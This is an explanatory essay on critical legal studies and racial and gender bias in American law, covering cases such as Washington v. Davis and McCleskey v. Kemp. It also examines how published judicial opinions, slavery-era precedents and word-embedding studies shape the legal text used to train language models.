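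Suppose a day's work in a mill is worth $30 to the mill owner, and a villager can make $10 a day by grazing animals on common land. If the two split the gain from a deal evenly, the wage will be $20, halfway between $10 and $30. Then the legislature gives the common land to a private owner, who fences it. The villager can now make nothing outside the mill, so an even split gives a wage of $15. The second contract is as voluntary as the first, and contract law has not changed, but the change in property law has moved $5 a day from the villager to the mill owner.

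The constitutional scholar Cass Sunstein argued in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) that the judges in the bakery case wrongly treated the existing law of property and contract as natural. That law had changed often. According to Harvard's overview, Joseph Singer found that American courts expanded the right of business owners to turn people away just as the struggle for racial inclusion was growing. The expanded right was therefore fairly recent, even if a later judge protected it as an ancient part of ownership.

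In 1984 Mark Kelman challenged economists who claimed to find the efficient legal rule without taking sides. Suppose a factory would lose $100,000 by ending its smoke. The neighbours could pay at most $50,000 to stop it, but if they already had a right to clean air, they would not sell it for less than $200,000. If the factory starts with a right to pollute, the neighbours cannot pay enough to stop it, and the smoke continues. If the neighbours start with a right to clean air, the factory will not pay their price, and the air stays clean. Both results count as efficient, so the economist needs a reason other than efficiency to choose who starts with the right.

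One objection to Hale is that if nearly every income is the product of coercion, calling an income coerced no longer distinguishes it from others. Bleeding Heart Libertarian raises this objection in *Are Markets Coercive?* against two groups that now quote Hale to condemn capitalism: progressive lawyers in the law-and-political-economy movement, and conservatives such as the writer Sohrab Ahmari. A 2026 journal article, also titled *Are markets coercive?*, offers a way to separate the worrying cases from the harmless ones, based partly on what alternatives a person has and how direct the pressure is.

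Hale had expected part of this objection. He insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, and he described high wages as coercive too when workers win them by threatening to leave. The objection is strong against the view that Hale proved markets unjust, since any system of property, including a socialist one, would stop most people from using most things without someone's permission. It does little damage to his narrower claim that the state has already chosen one set of property rules out of many. If he is right, a law that limits working hours replaces one public choice with another. The law may be good or bad, but the principle that the state should not interfere is no argument against it.

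### Discrimination as an act and as a condition

Courts also need a definition of racial discrimination. Alan Freeman's 1978 paper *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination Through Antidiscrimination Law* described two. From the victim's perspective, discrimination is the condition of belonging to a permanent underclass that lacks jobs, money and housing, and of always being seen as a member of a group before being seen as an individual. It lasts until those conditions change. From the perpetrator's perspective, discrimination is a series of wrongful acts by particular people, and a court has dealt with it once it has stopped those acts and undone their direct effects.

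Freeman argued that American courts nearly always looked for violations from the perpetrator's perspective, and that the requirements of fault and causation kept them from changing it. Only intentional discrimination counted as fault, so an official could escape liability by showing that a decision had a good reason, or no reason at all. To prove causation, a plaintiff had to trace each bad condition to the act of an identifiable wrongdoer, which is close to impossible when the condition has built up over a century. Courts could then attribute untraced conditions to accident or lack of merit. The idea of fault also implied that everyone else was innocent. Freeman thought this explained much of the anger about "reverse discrimination", because white people burdened by a remedy felt that they were being held responsible for something they had not done.

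Neither perspective was built into the law from the start. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that states could not segregate public schools by race. Freeman found several principles in the opinion that could explain the result. If the wrong was that officials sorted children by race, the remedy was to stop sorting. If the wrong was the oppression of Black people, as the Yale professor Charles Black argued in 1960, a court would have to look at how Black children lived and learned. On a third reading, the case promised an equal education. Later courts took little from the second and third readings. Freeman found this ironic, because under segregation a Black family could at least sue for equal school resources, and by 1978 it could not.

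The U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington v. Davis* (1976) confirmed the narrower approach. Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a federal test of vocabulary and reading. Black applicants failed at four times the rate of white applicants. Nobody claimed that the police department meant to exclude them, and it had worked hard to recruit Black officers, who made up 44 per cent of new recruits since August 1969. The test had been shown to predict results in the seventeen-week training course, but nobody had checked whether people who did well on it became better police officers.

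An appeals court had ruled for the rejected applicants by applying a rule from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court interpreted the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Under that rule, an employer whose test excludes Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants must show that the test measures something the job requires, whatever the employer intended. In this case, the justices held that a law or official act is not unconstitutional "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact". The Constitution also requires a discriminatory purpose. A court may infer that purpose from all the facts, including unequal impact, but the justices found no grounds to do so here. They added that Black applicants who failed had no better claim than white applicants who failed.

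That last remark makes sense only if fairness means giving everyone the same test. Freeman would have asked why so many more Black applicants than white applicants had weak reading scores, in a city whose schools were segregated by law until 1954. The case is close to a pure example of bias in the law itself, because the examiners marked every paper honestly and applied the same pass mark to everyone.

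The justices had a practical reason not to base the rule on impact alone. Justice Byron White wrote that such a rule could threaten many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on poor people, and so on Black Americans on average. This is a serious objection to the victim's perspective, which has no obvious limit. White was also admitting that much of American law had such effects. A middle course was possible, since the *Griggs* rule let an employer defend a test that excluded more Black applicants by showing that the job required it. Lawmakers face the same choice between purpose and effect when they write rules for discriminatory software.

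### What the Baldus study found

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) involved much better statistics and a much heavier penalty. In 1978 a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a Black man, of murdering a white police officer during a furniture store robbery. The jury recommended death, which Georgia law then required the judge to impose. McCleskey's lawyers argued in federal court that Georgia's death penalty was racially discriminatory. They relied on research by three professors, who had originally set out to learn whether Georgia's 1973 reform of its death penalty law had made sentencing less arbitrary and discriminatory (Baldus, Pulaski and Woodworth, 1989, *Procedural Reform of Jury Murder Convictions in Georgia, 1970-1978*).

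A study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s found that defendants charged with killing white people received the death penalty in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for those charged with killing Black people.

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
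| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

Without this breakdown, white defendants seem to fare worse, with 7 per cent sentenced to death compared with 4 per cent of Black defendants. Most killers are of the same race as their victims, so most Black defendants were accused of killing Black people. Prosecutors seldom sought the death penalty in those cases, which lowered the overall rate for Black defendants.

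Killings of white people might also have been worse crimes on average. To test this, the professors collected 230 other variables that could have explained the gap. Their best-known model included 39 of them and used the same kind of formula as the rearrest example earlier, in which each variable multiplies the odds of the outcome. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not. Killing a white victim multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3, and being a Black defendant multiplied them by 1.1. The justices wrote that killers of white victims were 4.3 times "as likely" to get death, but multiplying the odds by 4.3 raises the chance by less than that. If the killer of a Black victim had a 10 per cent chance of a death sentence, the odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 4.3 would give the killer of a white victim a chance of about 32 per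 cent.

Baldus told the trial court that race mattered most in the middle range of cases, where prosecutors and jurors "have a real choice as to what to do", and he placed McCleskey's case there. In that range, 34.4 per cent of white-victim cases ended in a death sentence, against 14.4 per cent of Black-victim cases. The race effect disappeared when a murder was so terrible that everyone would choose death. This is good evidence for the CLS view that bias enters where the law leaves a decision open, although most of the choices here were made by prosecutors and jurors, while the critics wrote mainly about judges.

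The trial judge did not trust the data. The researchers' questionnaires missed some of the circumstances that made a crime more or less serious, and the records often did not show whether a penalty hearing had taken place or the prosecutor had offered a plea bargain. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid and still ruled against McCleskey, by five votes to four.

Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion held that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The Court had accepted statistics as proof in cases about hiring and jury pools. Powell distinguished those cases because they involve fewer decision-makers and fewer variables, and because an employer or official can explain the numbers, whereas the Court thought Georgia had no practical chance to rebut the Baldus study. He wrote that discretion is essential to criminal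 justice, so the Court would need "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused it. To challenge the death penalty statute itself, McCleskey would have had to show that Georgia's legislature passed or kept it because of its expected racial effect. Powell added that a win for McCleskey would open the way to challenges involving other penalties, other minorities and gender, and that such arguments belonged before legislatures.

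Powell was right that an average cannot show what twelve particular jurors were thinking, but the same figures support a strong inference about individual cases. If 34 of every 100 middle-range killers of white victims were sentenced to death, and only 14 would have been had their victims been Black, then the victim's race made the difference for 20 of those 34. Justice William Brennan reasoned along these lines in dissent and described the majority's worry about further challenges as a fear of "too much justice". The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* reports that Powell later named McCleskey as the case in which he most wished he had voted differently.

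The Baldus study found bias in how Georgia law was applied, since the law did not allow anyone to weigh a victim's race. The perpetrator's perspective should help courts identify this kind of wrong. It did not help here because the pattern was spread across thousands of decisions by hundreds of prosecutors and jurors, and the Court looked for a culprit in a single decision.

### How law makes an arrangement look necessary

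Freeman also argued, as his title suggests, that laws against discrimination can make discrimination look legitimate. If courts outlaw a short list of wrongful acts, people may conclude that any remaining inequality is deserved. CLS writers called this effect legitimation, meaning that law makes an arrangement look fair or necessary when it could have been different.

Robert Gordon took the idea partly from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who thought rulers are safest when the people they rule accept the existing order as common sense. In "Critical Legal Histories", Gordon wrote that law's power lies less in force than in persuading people that the world it describes is "the only attainable world in which a sane person would want to live". This persuasion happens mostly outside courtrooms, as people learn to think of themselves as tenants, employees or trespassers. Harvard's overview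 gives the example of an employer who fires a worker for saying something annoying. Lawyers describe the firing as a right of private property, and that description appeals to everyone who wants to control a home or a car, including other workers.

Peter Gabel gave a more psychological account in "Reification in Legal Reasoning" (1980). To reify a human arrangement is to treat it as if it were a thing. Gabel argued that landlords and tenants play their roles partly because they see others doing the same and assume that everyone else accepts the arrangement. A judge then describes the pattern as a set of rights and duties, as if reporting a fact. Tenants who would like to live differently conclude that they are alone and keep paying the rent.

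Karl Klare's "Judicial Deradicalization of the Wagner Act" (1978) is the best-known case study. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers in the United States the right to form unions, bargain collectively and strike. Klare argued that its text could have supported a large change in who controlled the workplace, but that the Supreme Court chose a much less radical reading between 1937 and 1941. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), for example, the Court ruled for union activists whom the company had refused to take back after a strike. But the Court also stated in its opinion that an employer that has not violated the Act may keep its replacement workers when a strike ends, although the Act provided that nothing in it should diminish the right to strike. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Court held that a company could fire workers for occupying their factory, even though they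 did so after the company illegally refused to deal with their union.

Hale's analysis explains these decisions well. The justices took the owner's right to run the business as the baseline and treated the new rights of workers as exceptions, to be read no more widely than necessary. Klare went further and claimed that the decisions changed how the labour movement saw itself, as unions came to accept that their proper role was to negotiate a contract and then keep the peace until it expired.

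The first half of this argument rests on published judicial opinions, although the labour lawyer Matthew Finkin argued in 1984 that Klare had exaggerated how radical the Act ever was. The second half is much weaker, because Klare studied what judges wrote and offered little evidence about what workers believed. Many workers had practical reasons to like the arrangement. Union membership grew from under four million in 1935 to about ten million in 1941.

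Most writing on legitimation has the same gap. Alan Hyde, another labour lawyer sympathetic to the left, argued in 1983 that nobody had shown that people obey the law because they think it legitimate, when habit, fear and self-interest would explain their behaviour just as well. The psychologist Tom Tyler later supplied some of the missing evidence. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and their views on legitimacy depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had won. Tyler's results support the idea that a fair-looking procedure can make people accept a bad outcome. They do not show that law makes people think no other arrangement is possible, which was Gordon's and Gabel's more ambitious claim.

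### What rights and the rule of law did for people without power

The British Marxist historian E. P. Thompson had already argued that law cannot serve the powerful without also restraining them. His *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is about the Black Act of 1723, which made some fifty offences punishable by death, including hunting deer in disguise. Thompson found that England's ruling families used the Act to protect their own property. But he reasoned that law could make their rule look just only if it was sometimes just. Rulers who justified themselves by legal rules had to obey some of those rules, so poor people sometimes won in court. Thompson called this restraint on power "an unqualified human good".

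Morton Horwitz replied to Thompson in 1977 that the rule of law also prevents power from being used for good, and that fair procedures help those who have the money and skill to exploit them. Thompson and Horwitz can both be right. Thompson's argument is a problem mainly for anyone who thinks that legal fairness is only a disguise. Kennedy reports a sharper version of it from Europe, where some readers thought it was dangerous for Americans, who had never lived under fascism or communism, to question the rule of law. Kennedy did not find this absurd, but he pointed out that it does not answer any particular criticism of American law.

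A second reply came from scholars who shared the critics' view of American society. CLS writers such as Gabel and Tushnet had attacked rights themselves. They thought that rights are too vague to settle anything, encourage people to see themselves as isolated individuals, and persuade them to wait for a court when they could organise. Kimberlé Crenshaw answered in "Race, Reform, and Retrenchment" (1988) that this account assumes people stay in their place because they consent to it. She argued that for most of American history, force and white people's beliefs about Black Americans had kept Black Americans down. The civil rights movement succeeded by holding the country to its promises of equal citizenship. Crenshaw accepted that the victories had a drawback, because once the "whites only" signs had gone, many white Americans concluded that the remaining inequality was Black people's own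 fault. But she doubted that any language other than that of rights would have worked as well.

Patricia Williams, a law professor whose great-great-grandmother had been a slave, made the point with a story about looking for an apartment in New York at the same time as Gabel. Gabel, who is white, gave strangers a $900 cash deposit with no lease or receipt, because a handshake seemed friendlier. He was trying to escape a world in which people treated him as a lawyer before they treated him as a person. Williams wanted a detailed written lease, even though she was renting from friends. She worried that people would see a Black woman as unreliable or as someone without the power to make a contract at all, and a formal lease was a way to be taken seriously and gave her some protection.

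In *What's Wrong With Rights?*, Bartholomew and Hunt (1990) were baffled that left-wing professors could call rights "exactly what people don't need" while employers in the American Southwest were intimidating undocumented workers who did not know even their most basic rights. The practical record supports them. In Mississippi, fewer than 7 per cent of eligible Black adults had registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and nearly 60 per cent had done so by 1967. According to Harvard's overview, Gordon answered that people should use rights experimentally, knowing that nothing guarantees the results. Crenshaw could have accepted that, so the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested.

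Critical race theory, which Crenshaw and Williams helped to build, also kept much of CLS. The anthology *Critical Race Theory*, which Crenshaw and Thomas (1995) edited with two colleagues, places Freeman's article among the movement's intellectual precursors.

### The dispute over evidence

Trubek's "Where the Action Is" (1984) explains why many CLS writers refused to do statistical research. Some critics thought that such research takes the existing system's categories for granted and so makes the system look natural. They also thought that it explains behaviour by outside factors such as income, when what matters is how people understand their own situation. Trubek believed that good empirical work could withstand both criticisms.

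The first criticism has some force even against the Baldus study, which treated a defendant's criminal record as a "nonracial" variable. If the police had arrested Black men more readily than white men for the same conduct, a longer record would partly reflect race, and the model would have counted that part as a legitimate reason for a harsher sentence. Researchers can report results with and without such a variable, so the problem is a reason to do statistics critically rather than avoid them.

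The movement's refusal to count cases weakened its work, because some of its historical claims turned out to be doubtful. Horwitz had argued that American judges in the nineteenth century reshaped accident law to spare new industries the cost of the injuries they caused. Gary Schwartz, a specialist in accident law, checked this in 1981 by reading all the accident appeals that the high courts of New Hampshire and California decided in that century. He found that the judges were often strict with railways and other large companies and showed concern for injured people. Two states cannot settle the question for the whole country, but Horwitz had relied mostly on examples he chose himself.

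Other counts support the critics, but less strongly than the critics' language suggests. In 1987 Stanton Wheeler and three colleagues published a study of 5,904 cases that sixteen state supreme courts decided between 1870 and 1970. They classed governments and large businesses as stronger parties, and small businesses and individuals as weaker ones. The stronger parties did better, but only by about five percentage points. Their advantage may have been larger in ordinary trial courts, since appeals are a small and unusual share of all disputes. Even so, the advantage in these supreme courts was much smaller than the disparity Baldus found in Georgia, where the risk of a death sentence for the same crime could be several times as high depending on the victim's race.

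### Often, but not always

In 1986 a *Wall Street Journal* editorial said that CLS regarded law as "merely a tool for the rich". In *Some Realism About Critical Legal Studies* (1987), Fischl, a member of the movement, called such descriptions at best a profound misunderstanding. A few writers did invite the description, but saying that law often favours the powerful is different from saying that it must, and only the second claim would make law merely a tool.

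American courts have favoured different groups at different times. As Kennedy recounts, state and federal courts favoured employers after the Civil War and struck down much of the early New Deal in the 1930s. After the Second World War, more liberal judges attacked racial segregation, protected criminal defendants and rewrote much of the law on accidents, tenants and consumers, until business groups organised against them. Conservatives regained control of the courts in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Antidiscrimination Law*, Freeman judged that the Supreme Court's 1989 decisions had damaged civil rights more than those of any other term since the nineteenth century. One of them made it much harder for workers to challenge practices with unequal effects under the *Griggs* rule. Congress reversed most of that decision two years later.

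Some feminist and critical race scholars thought these swings mattered less than what stayed the same. Catharine MacKinnon, who developed much of the American law on sexual harassment, found CLS of little use to people for whom law was "all too determinate". Derrick Bell, a former civil rights lawyer and the founder of critical race theory, came to believe that Black Americans would never gain full equality. He attributed apparent exceptions to interest convergence, the idea that Black people make progress only when it also suits powerful whites. *Brown*, for example, was decided when segregation was embarrassing the United States in its competition with the Soviet Union for the support of African and Asian countries.

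Bell's explanation of *Brown* is plausible, and historians have since found official documents that support it. As a general theory, though, it is hard to disprove, because a supporter can nearly always find some powerful group that gained from a reform. Moyn thinks Bell was largely right about how predictably racial hierarchy returns, but that neither Bell nor MacKinnon explained how open-ended law produces that result when other readings are available. The Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional text behind both *Brown* and *McCleskey*, is vague enough to support very different decisions, yet American courts have reconciled it with inequality for most of its history.

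Moyn wants a theory that recognises both that law regularly serves dominant groups and that it remains open enough for other people to use. He notes that the people a system dominates seldom get to exploit this openness. He says law "routinely" serves oppression, but he supports this with examples rather than counts, so how strongly any particular court or field of law favours dominant groups still has to be measured.

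## What the written record of past cases contains and leaves out

Researchers measuring how far courts favour one group usually start with published judicial opinions. Developers of legal software often do too, because opinions are the largest body of text that shows judges applying the law. But judges write opinions in only a small, atypical share of disputes, and they choose which facts and reasons to include.

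### Which disputes end in an opinion

Most lawsuits end before a judge has to give reasons. Marc Galanter's "The Vanishing Trial" (2004) reports that 11.5 per cent of federal civil cases ended in a trial in 1962 but only 1.8 per cent in 2002. The figure has since fallen below 1 per cent. The Supreme Court noted in 2012 that guilty pleas accounted for 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state convictions, and the federal figure has hardly changed. People who plead guilty usually give up most grounds for appeal. Acquitted defendants rarely appear in appellate opinions either, because American prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal.

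State courts hear most American cases. The National Center for State Courts studied more than 900,000 civil cases from ten large urban counties and reported in 2015 that 4 per cent ended in a trial and that at least one side had no lawyer in 76 per cent. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, where figures existed, courts had decided more than 70 per cent of debt-collection suits by default, usually because the defendant never responded. A default judgment orders payment without testing the claim, and the judge seldom explains it. Banks still appear often in the law reports because they also fight larger cases, but the people who lose to them by default seldom appear.

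Federal appeals courts label more than 80 per cent of their opinions "unpublished", which means that later courts need not follow them. Commercial databases include many of these opinions, but the official bound volumes do not. Other disputes go to private arbitrators instead of courts, and arbitrators rarely publish their decisions. The labour scholar Alexander Colvin estimated in 2017 that employers required more than 60 million American workers to take legal claims to arbitration.

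Settlement also removes the easy cases. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $20,000. If both sides put the claimant's chance of winning at 90 per cent, the claimant should accept anything above $70,000 and the defendant should pay anything up to $110,000, so they can settle. If the claimant puts the chance at 80 per cent and the defendant puts it at 30 per cent, the claimant wants at least $60,000 and the defendant will pay at most $50,000, so they go to court. In general, the two sides litigate when

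(p₁ − p₂) × J > C₁ + C₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the claimant's chance, J is the sum at stake, and C₁ and C₂ are their costs.

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein used a model of this kind to conclude that the cases courts decide are mostly close ones. If both sides have the same amount at stake, they argued, claimants should win about half of those cases whatever the legal rule is. Later studies found many fields in which claimants win far more or far less than half. The model also does not fit default judgments, since nobody bargains in them. It works best for disputes between businesses with good lawyers. The model also supports Solum's suspicion that people who learn law from disputed appeals will think the law is more open than it is.

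The model also shows why win rates can mislead. If a new statute removed one of the tenants' defences, tenants with weak cases might stop fighting. The tenants who still went to court could win as often as before, although tenants as a group would be worse off.

In "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974), Galanter described how settlement can bias precedent. An insurer that handles thousands of similar claims can settle those likely to produce a bad precedent and fight those likely to produce a good one. An accident victim with a single claim has little reason to turn down a generous offer for the sake of later victims. Published precedents could therefore lean towards insurers, landlords and government agencies even if every judge were fair. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because settlements are usually confidential.

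### Reasons that judges leave out

The reasons a judge gives in an opinion may not be the real reasons for the decision. Spamann and Klöhn tested this in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016) by giving 31 US federal judges the same appeal and varying two details. They adapted the appeal from the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting Bosnian Serb forces. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that Perišić had "specifically directed" this support towards the crimes.

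Each judge had about an hour to read the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier decision by the tribunal's appeal judges. Some judges received a decision holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, while the others received one holding that it was required, which supported reversal. The researchers also replaced Perišić with one of two fictional defendants. Ante Horvat was a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who had publicly mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

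Law professors surveyed predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The gap was wider when the precedent supported conviction. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that in this condition every judge who had Vuković's case upheld the conviction, compared with 40 per cent of those who had Horvat's.

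The judges also wrote explanations, averaging 93 words. About 61 per cent mentioned precedent and 34 per cent the statute. None mentioned sympathy for the defendant, although it was the only one of the two details that had made a measurable difference. Someone who read only the explanations would conclude that the judges had worked out the law and applied it.

The experiment was small, with about eight judges for each version of the case. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could properly disagree with them. Posner and Saran add that remorse might be legally relevant if a judge took it as a sign that the defendant had not meant to aid the crimes. The defendants also differed in nationality, which may have influenced the judges too. Three judges seem to have made a mistake, since they gave reasons for upholding the conviction but voted to reverse it.

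Later experiments had mixed results. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students from elite American law schools, who followed the precedent and were not swayed by sympathy. The precedent was therefore clear enough for a willing reader to follow. But *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports no sympathy effect when 61 federal judges decided a car accident case, and at best weak evidence that the law affected the results or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. The experiments show that sympathy can decide a case without appearing in the written reasons, as Kennedy's account of the judge in the bus strike would suggest, but they do not show how often this happens in real cases.

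Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in an April 2026 lecture that language models learn the "official story" of law, according to the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He meant the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, as opposed to the motives and institutional pressures behind it. Posner and Saran, who gave the war crimes appeal to several language models, describe the official story as the view that law consists of clear rules and leaves judges little discretion. Legal realists and their successors wrote a great deal against this view, but Posner and Saran suspect that ordinary accounts of law outnumber these critiques in the models' training text, which they did not examine.

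The argument is strongest for programs that learn from judges' reasons. A program that learns from outcomes could pick up the effect of sympathy even if no one wrote it down, as long as its data recorded which defendants had shown remorse. Posner and Saran similarly suggest that a model trained further on judges' decisions might come to match them by learning which kinds of case go with which results. But if the data come from opinions, they contain only the facts the judge chose to include. In *Drennan*, Traynor mentioned how widely paving bids varied, which helped the contractor's case. A judge ruling for the paving company could have left that out. The facts in an opinion therefore often fit the result better than the facts in the parties' files would, so a program that predicts results from opinions may look more accurate than it would be before a decision.

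### Precedents from slavery

The written record also keeps old decisions in use. Justin Simard, a law professor at Michigan State University, started the Citing Slavery Project in 2020 to collect cases involving enslaved people and the later cases that cite them. Most were ordinary disputes about wills, debts and sales in which the property was people, rather than disputes about whether slavery was lawful, and lawyers filed them under contract or inheritance. Simard reports in The Conversation's *US laws created during slavery are still on the books* that the project has found more than 12,000 such cases, more than 40,000 cases that cite them, and dozens of citations from the 2010s, including some by the US Supreme Court.

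One of the best-known slavery cases is *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), in which the Supreme Court overturned the kidnapping conviction of a white man who had seized a Black family and forced them into slavery. According to The Daily Record's *Law school project finds slavery citations still being used today* (2025), 274 other rulings have cited it. Modern judges mostly cite it on how the Constitution divides power between the states and the federal government.

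A judge may also rely on a slave case indirectly, by relying on a later case that did so. Simard (2023), in *The Precedential Weight of Slavery*, estimates that 18 per cent of published American cases are slave cases, cite one, or cite a case that cites one. Simard drew a random sample of 200 slave cases from before 1866 and found 19,798 later cases exactly two citations away, or about 99 for each. At that rate, some 11,000 slave cases would have about 1.1 million cases two citations away, or roughly 16 per cent of the 6.7 million decisions in the database. Slave cases and the cases that cite them directly add another 1.6 per cent.

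The estimate is probably too high, because one later case can lead back to several slave cases, and scaling up from a sample counts it several times. The project has found about 40,000 cases that cite a slave case directly, well below the 75,000 to 110,000 that Simard expected, although it may not have found them all. Other errors lower the estimate, since Simard's search missed cases about enslaved people that never used the word "slave".

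The method also counts a passing mention in a long list of citations the same as a detailed discussion, and it includes citations that reject the earlier case. Simard's random sample of 200 cases of all kinds from the same period led to 27,794 cases two citations away, more than the slave cases did. Much of the 18 per cent therefore reflects how often American cases cite one another. The comparison supports Simard's main claim that judges have treated slave cases as ordinary law.

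It is harder to prove whether slavery shaped the rules themselves. In *Townshend v. Townshend* (1848), John Townshend of Maryland had left a will freeing the people he enslaved and giving them his property, because he believed God would otherwise punish him. His relatives challenged the will, and Maryland's highest court saw evidence that it came from a delusion. The court became one of the first in America to adopt the rule that judges can refuse to enforce parts of a will that come from an "insane delusion". Courts still use this rule, and critics say it lets judges impose conventional values on people with unusual wishes.

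Simard argues that fear of free Black people probably influenced the Maryland court. This is plausible, since many southern states restricted the freeing of slaves at the time. But an English court had used the rule in 1826, and courts in New York and Pennsylvania adopted it five years after *Townshend* without citing the Maryland case. Simard accepts that slavery's influence on a particular case may never be provable. A bad origin also does not make a rule unfair today. A rule about late payment may have come from the sale of a person and still be reasonable for the sale of a car. To show bias in the law itself, a critic has to show whom the rule disadvantages now.

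Simard told NPR, in a 2023 report reposted by Practice Source, that judges who cite slave cases leave out the connection to slavery about 80 per cent of the time. *The Bluebook*, the standard American guide to legal citation, now asks writers to flag such cases in brackets, but Ziff (2023) points out that this rule covers only academic writing. The flag will therefore be missing from most of the court opinions on which developers train their models.

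### Associations in judges' language

Judges rarely state a prejudice openly, but their choice of words may show one. Researchers look for such patterns with word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. In *Racial bias in legal language*, Rice, Rhodes and Nteta (2019) applied this method to more than a million American appellate opinions and found that the numbers for African-American names were closer to those for unpleasant words, while the numbers for European-American names were closer to those for pleasant words.

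*Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings* (Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr, 2022) measures stereotypes in word embeddings built from 12 million legal opinions dating back to 1650. It uses an effect size that runs from −2 to 2, where 0.5 counts as medium. European-American first names were more closely associated with pleasant words than African-American first names were, with an effect size of 0.88, compared with the 1.41 that earlier researchers had found in general web text. The association of men with careers and women with family was almost as strong as in web text, at 1.75 compared with 1.81.

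Opinions usually call people by their surnames, so the researchers also tested surnames that belong to one racial group at least 90 per cent of the time. Asian surnames were close to pleasant words but also to negative legal words such as "meritless" and "unfounded". Words for women were closer to "deny" and further from "grant" than words for men were, with a medium effect. A test using only pleasant and unpleasant words would have missed these legal associations, which matter more in court.

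It is less clear what these patterns mean. The "grant" list included "affirm", which helps a party who won in the lower court but hurts a convicted defendant who has appealed. Some surnames may also appear more often in kinds of cases that usually fail. For example, many immigration appeals involve people with Hispanic surnames, and courts reject most of these appeals. The association would then come partly from the mix of cases, even if judges treated each one fairly.

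Embeddings also reflect facts about society. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared the gender associations of occupations in ordinary text with US employment figures. In each decade, the strength of an occupation's association with women tracked the share of women working in it. A 1955 opinion saying that a father ran a company while a mother raised the children strengthens the link between men and careers, but it may describe that family accurately. The association shows bias in the judge's reasoning only if it led the judge to treat the mother's claim differently.

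Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024), in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, came closer to testing this by comparing judges. They trained separate embeddings for 139 federal appeals judges and scored each one's "gender slant" by how strongly that judge's opinions linked men with careers and women with family. The comparison relies on these courts assigning judges to cases almost at random, so that judges with high and low scores in the same court and year hear similar cases.

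A judge whose score was one standard deviation higher was 4.1 percentage points more likely to vote against expanding women's rights in cases about abortion, sex discrimination and sexual harassment. On average, judges voted that way about 61 per cent of the time. The effect was about a third as large as the difference between Democratic and Republican appointees. Such a judge was also one percentage point more likely to reverse female trial judges, relative to male ones. The overall reversal rate was about 18 per cent.

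This is the best evidence that wording can reveal attitudes that affect decisions, though the effects are modest. Courts assign cases at random, but high-scoring judges may share some other trait that affects their decisions and that the researchers could not control for. The scores may also partly reflect the kinds of family and workplace that judges had to describe, since older judges scored higher and had sat when fewer women had jobs. The method needs about 1.5 million words per judge, and the results were not consistent when the researchers included judges who had written less. However, a law student who read pairs of opinions in favour of women's rights found less empathy towards women in those by high-scoring judges, which suggests that the scores measure more than the facts of the cases.

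### The collections behind legal language models

The most important free source is Harvard's Caselaw Access Project, whose staff scanned about 40 million pages of law reports to build a database of nearly seven million decisions. It covers officially published opinions, so it leaves out most trial court decisions, settlements and guilty pleas. The scanning also introduced errors. Simard found, for example, that the software confused citations to an old series of Virginia reports with citations to Washington State's reports, because lawyers abbreviate both as "Wash."

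Lucia Zheng and colleagues at Stanford trained a legal language model in 2021 on about 3.4 million decisions from this collection, all from 1965 or later. A second large source is CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. The research group EleutherAI included its court opinions in the Pile, a public text collection released in 2020 that developers used to train several early open models. These opinions made up about 6 per cent of the Pile. EleutherAI's 2025 collection of openly licensed text, the Common Pile, draws on both sources.

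Much less is known about the most widely used models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish lists of their training texts. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which own the largest commercial databases of American law, can train on material that outsiders cannot inspect. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of a model's legal knowledge comes from court opinions and how much from textbooks, law firm websites or news stories.

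Coverage is also uneven. Matthews and colleagues found so few tribal court opinions in their source that they could test only 46 Native American surnames, and had to accept names with as few as 30 opinions each, instead of the 300 they required for most other groups. A model trained on such a collection will have seen little of how tribal judges explain tribal law, and far more of what federal and state judges have written about tribes.

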